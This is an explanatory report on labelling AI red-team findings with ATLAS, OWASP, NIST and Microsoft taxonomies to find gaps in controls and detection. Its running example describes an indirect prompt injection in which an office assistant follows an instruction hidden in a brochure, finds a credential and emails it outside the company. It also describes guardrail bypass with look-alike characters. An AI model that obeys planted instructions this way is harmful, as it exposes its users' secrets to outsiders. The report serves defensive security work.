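# Mapping AI red-team findings to attack-technique lists to measure control and detection coverage

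## What does it mean to map a red-team finding, and why do it?

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with its owner's consent, to learn how it fails. The testers may be people, automated tools or both. They often target a whole product, which combines a language model with the files it can search, the tools it can operate and the filters around it. They record what they tried, on which system, and what happened, and each record is a finding. Mapping a finding means labelling it with a technique from a published list of attacks, such as MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI systems. An organisation can then compare the labelled findings with its defences to look for kinds of attack that it fails to stop or detect.

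### From an attempt to a gap

In an invented example, a company's staff use an office assistant, built on a language model, that can read documents, search company files and send messages. A red team hides an instruction in the text of a supplier's brochure and emails it to an employee, who asks the assistant for a summary. The assistant writes the summary, which is all the employee sees, but it also follows the hidden instruction. It searches the company files for credentials (passwords and access keys), finds one that the testers planted, and sends it to an address outside the company.

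Mapping starts from an attempt, meaning one run of the attack, and the finding that records it. A finding often has to summarize many attempts because a language model can respond differently to the same input. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) define the attack success rate as the share of test inputs that produce a failed response. They warn that a rate from one session may not be reproducible and suggest repeated runs. For the office assistant, a useful finding therefore states how many times the testers tried the brochure and how many times a credential left the company.

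The analyst next labels the finding with a technique, here prompt injection through a document that the model reads, and lists the controls and detections the company has for that technique. A control is a measure that prevents the attack or limits its damage, such as a rule that the employee must approve any message to an outside address. A detection is an alert that a rule raises from recorded data, for instance when the assistant searches for passwords. The company has a gap if it has neither, or if it has a suitable filter that was running and the brochure still got through. A list of purchased security products would not show the second kind of gap, which is a good reason to start from findings.

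### Tactic, technique and procedure

MITRE, a US not-for-profit organisation, also maintains ATT&CK, an older knowledge base of attacks on conventional computer systems. ATLAS follows ATT&CK's design, and both describe attacks at three levels. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* on ATT&CK defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for an action, a technique as how the attacker achieves that aim, and a procedure as the specific way the attacker carries out the technique.

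MITRE's own example is password theft. The tactic is credential access, meaning the attacker wants login details. The technique is credential dumping, or extracting those details from where an operating system keeps them. Its sub-techniques name the particular store the attacker reads. A procedure is more concrete, for example using PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to get inside the process that handles logins and copy credentials from its memory. That procedure involves several techniques, since ATT&CK has separate entries for using the scripting tool, intruding into another process and dumping credentials.

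The office assistant's case divides in the same way. When the assistant reads the brochure, the attacker's tactic, or aim, is to make it act on outside instructions. The technique is prompt injection through content that the model reads. The procedure is everything specific to this test: the wording of the instruction, where it was hidden in the brochure, and the employee's request that triggered it. A reworded instruction in a calendar invitation would be a different procedure but the same technique. The later steps, finding the credential and sending it out, serve other tactics and need their own labels.

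ATT&CK gives each technique an identifier but lists procedures only as examples on a technique's page. Labelling a finding with a technique therefore records the general method but drops most of the detail, so two findings with the same label may need different repairs. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) say in *MITRE ATT&CK*, which sets out the design of the knowledge base, that anyone who maps to ATT&CK should be able to explain which procedures they cover.

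### Evasion, guardrail bypass, jailbreak and prompt injection

Red-team reports on AI systems use four terms that are easy to confuse. They differ in which part of the system fails.

Evasion is an attack on a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker alters an input so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category, for example by modifying a malicious file until a malware detector rates it harmless. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. According to an OECD summary, the taxonomy lists evasion under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI.

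A guardrail bypass defeats a filter that inspects a language model's inputs or outputs. Many guardrails are classifiers, so a bypass is often an evasion attack on the guardrail. In one study that Srivastava and colleagues review, methods such as invisible characters and look-alike letters got past widely used guardrails in up to 100% of cases. Bypassing an input filter only gets the attacker's text to the model, which may still refuse the request.

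In a jailbreak, the model produces something that its developer trained it to refuse or its operator told it to refuse. Prompt injection exploits a different weakness. A language model does not receive instructions and data through separate channels, so an attacker can put instructions where the system expects data (NIST, 2025). The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the model's input, and indirect when the attacker plants them in outside material that the model will read, such as a web page or the supplier's brochure.

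The attack on the office assistant is an indirect prompt injection and doesn't require a jailbreak. The assistant searches files and sends messages, as it ordinarily does, but for the wrong person. Limiting where it may send messages would address this problem directly, whereas training the model to refuse requests for dangerous content would do little to fix it.

In practice the terms overlap. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack and notes that an attacker can inject a jailbreak to override the operator's instructions. Microsoft's security alerts also describe a jailbreak as an attack by direct prompt injection. One finding can therefore fit more than one of these terms, and an analyst who picks a single term should record which part of the system failed.

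### Tested, stopped, alerted

Organisations often show mapping results as a grid, with one cell for each technique and a colour for its status. The grid can show whether anyone tested the technique, whether a control stopped it, and whether anyone got an alert. These are three separate questions, and the table gives the possible answers for the office assistant.

| What happens | Tested? | Stopped? | Alert? |
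|---|---|---|---|
| A filter removes the hidden instruction and raises an alert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A filter removes the hidden instruction and nobody hears of it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The credential leaves the company and an alert follows | Yes | No | Yes |
| The credential leaves the company and nobody hears of it | Yes | No | No |
| Nobody tries the attack | No | Unknown | Unknown |

Published charts use the word "coverage" for different columns of this table. Promptfoo, an automated red-teaming tool, lists the ATLAS tactics and marks those it has no direct checks for as coverage gaps, so coverage there refers to testing. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a software security non-profit, likewise tells testers to report untested areas explicitly as findings. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *AI Threat Protection* rates a Microsoft monitoring product against ATT&CK techniques.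 One entry is rated "detect" and "partial" because the product can raise an alert when someone reaches an AI service through the anonymous Tor network. That rating refers to alerts, and the access may well go ahead.

Other charts use one colour scheme for several questions. Gray Swan sells both red-team testing and filters, and its *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map* (2026) applies one legend ("direct", "partial", "out of scope") to three products together. The headline figure is direct coverage of 13 of 14 tactics, or 93%. That figure alone doesn't show whether a tactic counts because the company can attack with it, block it or detect it.

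Microsoft's products illustrate the difference between blocking and alerting. Microsoft sells a guardrail, Prompt Shields, and a monitoring service, Defender for Cloud, that raises alerts about it. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists two alerts for jailbreak attempts on a deployed model. Defender for Cloud raises one when Prompt Shields blocks an attempt, and the other when Prompt Shields detects an attempt but lets it pass because of the customer's filter settings or low confidence in the detection. Both alerts have medium severity and the same two MITRE tactics, privilege escalation (gaining more permissions than one should have) and defence evasion. A chart that colours in every tactic with an alert would therefore look the same whether the guardrail had blocked the attack or let it through to the model.

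A block without an alert is harder to document because it leaves little to see. Bansal (2026) describes one on Microsoft's support forum, in *Defender for Cloud not generating alerts for Azure OpenAI jailbreak attempts*. He had switched on the monitoring service and sent known jailbreak prompts to his own model. Prompt Shields blocked them, but after several days of testing the list of AI alerts was still empty. A Microsoft moderator replied that blocked or low-risk activity may not always create an alert, and suggested checking the settings and display filters. Nobody in the exchange established the cause, and a faulty set-up could account for this one customer's experience. Still, he discovered the missing alerts only because he tested for them separately.

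If a control blocks an attack without raising an alert, the company is protected from that attempt, but defenders have no reason to investigate and the attacker can keep trying variants until one gets through. If the attack raises an alert but isn't blocked, defenders have a chance to respond, but the credential may have left the company before anyone reads the alert.

The answers can also change from one step of an attack to the next. The office assistant might follow the hidden instruction and find the credential before a filter on outgoing messages stops the last step. The injection would have succeeded even though the theft failed, so recording the whole test as "stopped" would hide a weakness that another attack could use. Defenders at European financial firms already keep step-by-step records of this kind for conventional attacks under TIBER-EU, a framework for red-team tests. The European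 Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires them to go through the red team's actions one by one and note which controls detected an action and, where applicable, stopped it automatically. They also search their logs for actions that left a trace but raised no alert. An optional form in the annex has a space for the ATT&CK identifier and separate spaces for detection and prevention.

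### Where the practice came from

ATT&CK grew out of an attempt to measure detection. From 2010 MITRE ran a research environment called the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX) on a live part of its own corporate network, with more than 200 closely monitored machines according to TechTarget's *Mitre ATT&CK framework*. The researchers assumed that an intruder had already got in, and regularly ran exercises in which one team imitated known attackers while another tried to find them in the data. Strom and colleagues give the main measure of success as a question: "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" To answer it, both teams needed the same description of that behaviour, which ATT&CK provided. The attacking team used it to plan scenarios, and the defending team used it to measure progress. MITRE built the first version in September 2013 and released ATT&CK to the public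 in May 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

Security teams call this kind of cooperation purple teaming because it combines an attacking red team with a defending blue team. In most red-team tests, the defenders don't know that a test is under way, which shows whether they would notice a real intruder but teaches them little during the test. After more than 75 TIBER tests, participants wanted guidance on working together, and the ECB's *Publication of TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* (2022) provided it. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) requires a joint exercise in every test, no later than ten weeks after the secret phase ends. In this exercise, the two teams can review weaknesses the test exposed, attacks the red team had no chance to try, and other steps it might have taken.

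The same method works on AI systems. In a Microsoft training workshop, participants set up a small AI deployment and test it with a jailbreak attempt, a simulated phishing link and a simulated suspicious client program. Each should produce a different alert, which the participants then examine. The exercise checks that the alerts arrive and that staff can read them. It is weaker evidence that unfamiliar attacks would trigger alerts, because the organisers chose the triggers to match existing alerts.

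### What organisations want from it

The most immediate benefit of mapping is a common vocabulary. A red-teamer may describe the office assistant's failure as a poisoned brochure, while the engineer responsible for the product calls it a parsing problem and the monitoring team calls it an odd outgoing message. A shared label helps them see that they are discussing the same event. It also helps people who never saw the test understand the finding. HackerOne's *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, a vendor's account of its own service, describes reports that automatically cross-reference each accepted finding to ATLAS and NIST's risk management framework, so that security and compliance staff work from the same evidence.

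Organisations also want to compare tests over time. Suppose the company tests its assistant in March, adds an approval step for outside messages and tests again in September. By then the testers will probably word their attacks differently and hide them in new places, and the supplier may have replaced the underlying model. The two tests still share a technique label, though a better result in September could come from the approval step, the new model or weaker attacks.

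The remaining reason to map findings is to decide what to fix first. Strom and colleagues describe a gap assessment as a search for the parts of an organisation that lack defences or visibility, and they recommend using the results to prioritise security spending and to compare products before buying them. Labels help by grouping related findings. If five different kinds of document all hijack the office assistant, giving those findings the same label suggests a shared cause, and the company may do better to restrict what the assistant can send than to write a filter for each document. However, testers who spend most of their time on documents will find most of their problems there, so the number of findings under a label reflects the testers' choices as well as the system's weaknesses.

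## Which lists of attack techniques cover AI systems, and how do they differ?

Several published lists can supply a label for the finding about the office assistant, but their entries describe different kinds of things. Entries in ATLAS and ATT&CK are attacker actions, while those in the two OWASP Top 10 lists for AI are risks to an application. NIST's entries are classes of attack, and Microsoft's taxonomy of AI agents lists ways agents can fail. A company that changes lists will therefore count different gaps, even if its findings and defences stay the same.

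### ATLAS: an attacker's action

MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as a "living knowledge base" of tactics and techniques, drawn from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. MITRE intends the list for threat assessments, internal red teaming, finding ways to mitigate attacks, and reporting new ones.

ATLAS is a matrix with a column for each tactic, listing the techniques that serve it. Some techniques have sub-techniques. For example, prompt injection (AML.T0051) is divided into direct, indirect and triggered injection. In triggered injection, a user's action or a system event sets off the instructions.

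An analyst who reads only the column headings could miss some of what a technique does for an attacker. According to MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, prompt injection can be a way to gain initial access, which is a separate tactic, but PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, shows the technique under Execution.

ATLAS also contains case studies, which break an incident or exercise into steps and link each step to a technique. Since October 2021, technique pages have shown these steps as examples, according to MITRE's release notes (2021). The steps are procedures in the sense used earlier, so they show some of the variety that a single technique label covers. One case study describes an attack on a facial recognition system used by a tax authority, with losses of more than $77 million.

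Each technique can also have mitigations, which MITRE describes as security concepts and classes of technology that can stop an attack from succeeding. Some mitigations don't fit that description well. For example, PromptRiskDB lists "AI Telemetry Logging" as a mitigation for prompt injection, but logging only supplies data that a detection could use to raise an alert. A company that marks prompt injection as controlled because it has adopted one of the listed mitigations may therefore have nothing in place that stops the attack.

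The maturity field grades the evidence behind each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced it with three values:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realised: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

PromptRiskDB lists prompt injection as realised. This rating is useful for deciding what to test first, but it doesn't measure how often attackers use a technique, how much harm it does, or how exposed a particular company is. If a red team succeeds against the office assistant with a technique that ATLAS rates only as feasible, the company's system is still vulnerable to it.

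### How ATLAS has changed

MITRE has added techniques to ATLAS quickly. In October 2021, ATLAS had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques. Version 5.0.0, released in September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, lists 16 tactics and 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, released in November 2025. MITRE's data file of 27 May 2026 contains 16 tactics and 101 techniques, about 50% more techniques than version 5.0.0.

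In September 2025 MITRE began adding techniques specific to AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools with little supervision. It worked on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. Version 5.0.0 of MITRE ATLAS added entries for poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and sending data out through its tools. It also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a company that had recorded only the old name would no longer find it in the matrix.

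A larger group of contributors joined through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with its member organisations in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, for contributing to the phase that ended with the April 2026 updates. They credit the project with helping to update and expand ATLAS through more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project also added a maturity filter to the matrix and began writing scripts that imitate attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Separately, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely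 on.

During the same phase, ATLAS moved to monthly releases. New attacks now get an entry sooner, but a company's coverage figure can change while its defences stay the same. A company with defences for the same 50 techniques would have covered 76% of the list in September 2025 and 50% in May 2026, because MITRE described more attacks in between.

Published totals also depend on what people count. EC-Council, a training and certification company, gives 170 techniques for ATLAS, which probably includes sub-techniques. The number of tactics varies too. Expel (2026), a company that monitors customers' systems for attacks, says its detections cover 13 of 16 ATLAS tactics, or 81%, while Gray Swan's 93% came from 13 of 14. The 13 tactics may not be the same in both cases.

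### ATT&CK's share of an AI attack

ATLAS complements ATT&CK, and describing an attack on an AI system often requires both. For example, an attacker may use a credential that the office assistant finds to log in to an ordinary server. ATT&CK is much larger than ATLAS. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems. It also has 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics, which describe how to find techniques in recorded data.

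ATLAS techniques are less well linked to defences. D3FEND, MITRE's knowledge graph of defensive techniques, links attacks to defences through the digital artifacts that both involve, such as files and network traffic. It includes the ATLAS entries for direct and indirect prompt injection but does not yet have artifacts for either.

The boundary between the two lists is also changing. In October 2026, version 20 of ATT&CK added techniques that target AI or use it. In April, MITRE had split the ATT&CK tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but the ATLAS data file of late May still had Defense Evasion. A company that combines the two lists in one chart therefore has to decide whether each ATLAS technique under Defense Evasion belongs under Stealth, Defense Impairment or both.

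### OWASP: a ranked risk

OWASP first published its Top 10 for LLM Applications in 2023, for people who build software on language models. Its ten entries mix attacks, weaknesses and outcomes. In the 2025 edition, prompt injection (LLM01:2025) is an attack. Excessive agency (LLM06:2025) is a design weakness in which the application has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task requires. Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02:2025) is an outcome, and misinformation (LLM09:2025) can occur without an attacker.

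The first three all apply to the office assistant. The brochure contained an injected instruction, the assistant could send messages anywhere without approval, and a credential left the company. An engineer may find excessive agency the most useful of these labels because it points to a permission that the company can remove. ATLAS describes the attacker's actions, so an analyst has to work out separately which feature of the product made them possible.

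OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. Its first entry is agent goal hijack (ASI01), in which an attacker redirects what an agent is trying to do. The second is tool misuse, in which an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. The office assistant's case again fits both entries.

The number in an OWASP label is a rank, and a risk can change rank between editions. LLM06 was sensitive information disclosure in the 2023 list but is excessive agency in the 2025 list. An analyst comparing tests from different years therefore needs the edition as well as the label.

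### NIST: a class of attack

NIST's taxonomy is instead meant to give standards and guidance a common language. NIST (2019) published a first draft that October and replaced it in 2023 with a draft of what became the AI 100-2 series. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies each attack by the kind of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

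Besides evasion, the attacks on predictive AI in the taxonomy include data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and privacy breaches, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication.

The attack on the office assistant belongs to the deployment stage because the model had already finished training. The attacker's goal is to compromise privacy by obtaining a credential, and the capability required is control over a resource the model will read, here the brochure. The attacker needs no access to the model itself, so hiding its internal details would not have prevented the attack. ATLAS describes the same event as a sequence of actions, which is more useful for reconstructing what happened but doesn't sort attacks by the access they require.

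The 2025 edition also added an index. In a presentation on the changes, Vassilev said that readers can use it to refer precisely to individual attacks and mitigations, and that it should help companies build products that check compliance. Without an index, an auditor citing an attack has to refer to a passage in a long document.

NIST released a draft of the next edition in its AI 100-2 series on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) give the document a new number, SP 2400-102 E2026. Their abstract describes the same arrangement as before, by type of machine learning, life-cycle stage and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but uses "SI systems" where the series had "AI systems". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super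 intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". An organisation that searches NIST documents by keyword will need both terms. The draft may still change after the comment period, so findings labelled under the 2025 edition can keep those labels until NIST publishes a final version.

### Microsoft: a way of failing

Microsoft's AI red team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. The taxonomy divides failures of AI agents into security failures, which an attacker causes, and safety failures, which harm users or others and can happen without an attacker. It also separates failures that are new with agents from existing AI failures that matter more when the system can act.

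A list of failure modes can include events that a list of attacker actions excludes. For example, the office assistant might misunderstand an employee's request and send a confidential file to the wrong supplier. Microsoft's taxonomy lists misinterpreted instructions as a safety failure, but ATLAS leaves them out because there is no adversary, even though the same approval step for outside messages would guard against both the mistake and the attack. However, a failure mode gives little information about how an attacker would cause it, so a red team planning a test would still need a source of techniques.

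### One finding in six lists

The table shows which entry in each list covers the hidden instruction in the brochure or the theft that followed. The last column gives a distinction that the entry captures or misses.

| List | Entry for the finding | What the entry separates or merges |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Separates indirect from direct injection; jailbreaks have their own technique |
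| ATT&CK | Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | Records the search for a badly stored credential, without the injection that led to it |
| OWASP, LLM applications | Prompt injection (LLM01:2025) | Merges direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks |
| OWASP, agentic applications | Agent goal hijack (ASI01) | Merges different ways of redirecting an agent |
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection | Separates it from direct attacks, which include jailbreaks |
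| Microsoft | Cross-domain prompt injection | Names the route, outside content, and treats it as a security failure |

ATLAS can divide this test much more finely. Preparing the text is LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065), and the resulting leak could be LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057). Version 5.0.0 also added entries for harvesting credentials from the documents a model can search and for sending data out through an agent's tools. One finding might get one label or five, depending on how much of the attack the analyst records.

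There is disagreement over whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. NIST's January 2024 edition placed it under direct prompt injection, which Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", called a misclassification. His objection makes sense if a taxonomy sorts attacks by which part of the system fails. But a taxonomy organised by the attacker's access has some reason to group the two, because an attacker may type similar words into the same box in both cases. ATLAS doesn't fully separate them either. It has an entry for jailbreaks (AML.T0054), but its definition of direct prompt injection includes misusing a model to generate harmful content.

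Grouping jailbreaks with indirect prompt injection can hide an untested attack. Suppose a red team tries 200 jailbreaks on the office assistant, which refuses them all, but never sends it a document with hidden instructions. The company would have 200 successful defences against prompt injection under OWASP's broad entry, but no tests under ATLAS's indirect sub-technique.

### Why a mapping between lists loses information

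Organisations that must report under more than one list often use a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one list to those of another. An entry in either list usually matches several in the other, so translating an entry into the other list and back may not return the original.

The *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a crosswalk on a personal website, groups related entries that aren't equivalent. Its row for prompt and input manipulation includes OWASP's prompt injection, system prompt leakage and agent goal hijack, two ATLAS techniques, and an ATT&CK technique for obfuscated files. It also includes "Map" and "Measure", which are functions in NIST's framework for managing AI risk, not attacks. System prompt leakage, the exposure of an operator's hidden instructions, is often a consequence of prompt injection. The ATT&CK technique mainly concerns disguising malicious files and code, which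 resembles disguising a prompt but calls for different detections. According to the crosswalk, the row applies to a whole domain, and its more detailed links come from keywords.

Translating several narrow entries into one broad entry loses information. Suppose the company has a control that stops direct injection but nothing for indirect injection. In ATLAS, these are separate sub-techniques, so one is covered and the other is a gap. Both translate to LLM01:2025, which has to be given a single status. If someone marks it "covered" and a colleague later translates it back to ATLAS, both sub-techniques appear covered, even though the company still has no control for indirect injection.

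Translation in the other direction adds detail that nobody observed. An old finding that says only "LLM01" might describe a typed instruction, a poisoned document or a jailbreak. An analyst can choose the right ATLAS entry by returning to the test record, but a crosswalk can't make that choice. The safer practice is to label each finding from its record in every taxonomy the organisation needs and to use the crosswalk only for suggestions. It also helps to note whether a match is exact, broader, narrower or merely related. (Analysts can disagree even within one taxonomy, which is a separate problem.)

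Crosswalks also go out of date. Bergeron and Robbins (2025) point out in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* that mappings are usually tied to the version of ATT&CK they were made with, while MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year. A change to either list can now make a crosswalk between ATT&CK and ATLAS outdated, and ATLAS can change every month.

Some organisations build a larger, combined taxonomy. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the problem, which Cisco describes as ranging from harmful outputs and poisoned data to collusion among agents. That is a fair description of lists with different purposes, though Cisco has its own framework to promote. A combined framework also adds maintenance work, because it needs mappings to the lists that customers, suppliers and regulators already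 use.

### Who should use which list

The OWASP lists are the easiest place for engineers to start, because ten entries fit into a design review and several name something the team can change, such as an unnecessary permission. Teams that build agents can add Microsoft's failure modes, particularly to cover mistakes that happen without an attack. ATLAS is useful for working through how an attacker would proceed. In April 2026, the software consultancy Thoughtworks recommended that teams assess ATLAS for this kind of threat modelling. It had found that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise".

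A security operations team, which monitors systems and investigates alerts, has more use for ATLAS and ATT&CK together, because an alert is evidence of an action and both lists describe actions. Both also suit the tools such teams already have. MITRE supplies ATLAS data in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, and as layers for a version of Navigator, the web application security teams use to colour and annotate the ATT&CK matrix. An OWASP label such as excessive agency gives an investigator less to search for, because it describes a condition of the product that may have existed for months before anyone exploited it.

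Auditors need to show which attacks an organisation considered and cite them in a way others can check. NIST's taxonomy suits this work because it has precise references, dated editions and a public comment process. Auditors still need test records, because the taxonomy doesn't show whether a control works. They may also receive evidence labelled in ATLAS, because the red team and monitoring staff use it. That evidence should include the ATLAS version and keep the original labels beside any NIST ones, so that the auditor can check the mapping against the findings.

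## How does a finding get its technique label, and would another analyst choose the same one?

To label a finding, an analyst records what happened, splits the attack into steps, matches each step to an entry in a taxonomy, and keeps the evidence with the label. Two careful analysts can make different choices at any of these points. Several studies have measured how often they do, but in conventional security rather than AI red teaming.

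### What to record before choosing a label

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team records its findings. Each record identifies the model or application under test and the actor the testers imitate, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user. It also lists the tactics, techniques and procedures used, which the team maps to ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can. Finally, it gives the weakness that made the attack possible and the impact, such as harmful content or extra privileges.

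A finding is easier to label when its record also includes the attacker's access, the input channel, the observed behaviour, the number of attempts and the evidence. The table shows a complete record for the office assistant, with invented numbers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Office assistant with file search and messaging; model version and filter settings on the test date |
| Actor | Outsider posing as a supplier |
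| Access | Can email an employee; has no account and no access to the model |
| Input channel | Text of a brochure attached to an email |
| Procedure | Wording and position of the hidden instruction; the employee's request for a summary |
| Observed behaviour | Assistant searched the files, found a planted credential and sent it to an outside address |
| Attempts | 20 in total: followed the instruction in 14, found the credential in 11, sent it in 9 |
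| Weakness | Assistant can message any address without approval |
| Impact | A credential left the company |
| Evidence | The brochure, the log of tool calls and a copy of the outgoing message |
| Labels | At least one per step, with the taxonomy, its version and the analyst's confidence |

The input channel often determines the label. Here the label is indirect injection, because the instruction arrived in a brochure. The access field helps the company judge how worried to be, since far more people can email an employee than can log in to an employee's account.

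Readers also need to know what the prompts were about to interpret the number of attempts. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a banking chatbot, for which test prompts unrelated to banking can produce a misleading success rate. The record should therefore include the prompts or at least describe their subject.

The procedure field records detail that a technique label leaves out. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a review of prompt injection attacks, sorts ATLAS entries by what they describe and finds that direct, indirect and triggered injection differ in how the instruction reaches the model. Among the entries it reviews, only three named techniques and a list of strategies under jailbreaking describe how an attacker constructs the prompt. Two brochures that disguise their instructions differently would therefore share a label, though a filter might catch only one of them.

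### Splitting the attack into steps

A useful rule is to start a new step when the attacker's aim changes or when a different control could stop the attack. Under this rule, the office assistant's case has three steps: the assistant accepts the hidden instruction, finds the credential and sends it out. Writing the brochure could count as an earlier step, but it happens outside the company, which has no controls or telemetry there.

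The analyst should label each step from what the testers observed, even if they had planned a longer attack. In six of the 20 attempts, the assistant ignored the hidden instruction, so those attempts are evidence about injection but not about data theft. The assistant had a credential to send in only 11 attempts, and it sent the credential in nine of them. The success rate for data theft is therefore 82%, compared with 45% for the attack as a whole. If the analyst attached the data-theft label to all 20 attempts, the company would appear to have prevented theft 11 times instead of two.

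Observing an action may not show why it happened. A logged password search, for example, could be innocent, because employees sometimes ask an assistant to find a password. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) reports that recent work at MITRE found many ATT&CK techniques ambiguous without the surrounding context. A red team can supply that context with little effort by sending the same brochure without the hidden instruction. If the assistant writes a summary and does nothing else, the instruction very probably caused the original search. An analyst who has seen this comparison can reasonably give the label high confidence.

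Some steps won't match any entry. Leaving such a step unlabelled, with a note, is better than forcing it into the nearest technique, where it would look like evidence about something else. The analyst can also propose a new entry to MITRE, which Cunningham and Dotter say has made this easier.

### Labels for the office assistant

The table gives an ATLAS label for each step and another that an analyst could defend. All three labels in the middle column appear in the 2026 version of ATLAS that *SoK: PIAtlas* reviewed.

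| What the testers observed | ATLAS label | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant followed an instruction hidden in the brochure | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered (AML.T0051.002) |
| Assistant searched company files and found a credential | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) |
| Assistant sent the credential to an outside address | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) |

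Another analyst might label the injection *Triggered*, because MITRE's definition of that term overlaps with the definition of indirect injection. The employee's request for a summary is arguably the kind of user action that *Triggered* covers. But something has to make the model read the content in every indirect injection, so nearly all of them would count as triggered on this reading. It seems more useful to reserve the label for instructions that wait for a particular event, such as the start of an automated overnight task.

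The search for the credential is the hardest step to label. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* applies when an attacker uses access to an agent to operate its tools, including to retrieve sensitive information from connected data sources. MITRE's *Data from AI Services* applies when an attacker uses an organisation's AI services to collect sensitive information. Both fit this step. ATLAS also has a technique called AI agent tool credential harvesting. Arpashree's *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI* describes it as using an agent's connected tools to retrieve secrets such as access keys.

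The table uses AI Agent Tool Invocation because the log of tool calls supports it directly. The credential label depends on knowing what the attacker wanted. A red team knows this because it wrote the instruction, so the analyst can add that label too. Someone investigating a real attack might have only the log. The company should write down which labels it chooses and apply them every time, or the March and September tests will differ just because the findings were labeled inconsistently.

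The last step is easier to label because MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* specifically includes using prompt injection to send emails through a legitimate tool. *LLM Data Leakage* is broader and would fit better if the assistant had revealed the credential in its answer. The distinction affects the fix, since restricting outgoing messages would stop the email but not keep the assistant from displaying a credential on the screen.

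### A clear label and a disputable one

Some findings are simpler to label. If the red team gets an altered malicious file past the company's malware classifier, the ATLAS technique for evading an AI model (AML.T0015) fits well, because one model misclassified one input and the analyst doesn't have to infer what else happened.

A guardrail bypass can look almost identical but leave more room for argument. Suppose a tester replaces some letters in a harmful request with look-alike characters. The guardrail lets the request through, and the assistant answers it. An analyst could choose among three labels:

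- Evading an AI model (AML.T0015), because the guardrail is a classifier and the altered text fooled it.
- Direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000), because the tester typed the text as a user, and MITRE includes misusing a model to generate harmful content in that definition.
- Jailbreak (AML.T0054), because the assistant produced something it should have refused.

MITRE's general definition of prompt injection makes the choice harder, since MITRE notes that attackers may design an injection to bypass a model's defences.

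Splitting the attack by component removes most of the disagreement. The analyst can label the guardrail's mistake as evasion and the assistant's answer as a jailbreak. If the assistant had refused, only the evasion label would apply, and the company would know that the guardrail failed but the model's training worked. A single jailbreak label would not show which component failed. The analyst still has to decide whether to add direct prompt injection. Because the definitions overlap, that choice depends on company convention.

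### Labels that tools attach automatically

Automated red-teaming tools can produce hundreds of findings in a few hours, more than most teams would label by hand, so many tools attach labels themselves. The simplest method is a fixed table that links each type of test to a taxonomy entry before the test runs.

Promptfoo links its tests to ATLAS tactics and lists its test for indirect prompt injection under initial access, AI attack staging and exfiltration. The test is relevant to all three, but a company that reports results by tactic could count one finding three times. Unless someone checked the record, the finding would also appear under exfiltration even if the assistant followed a hidden instruction without sending any data out.

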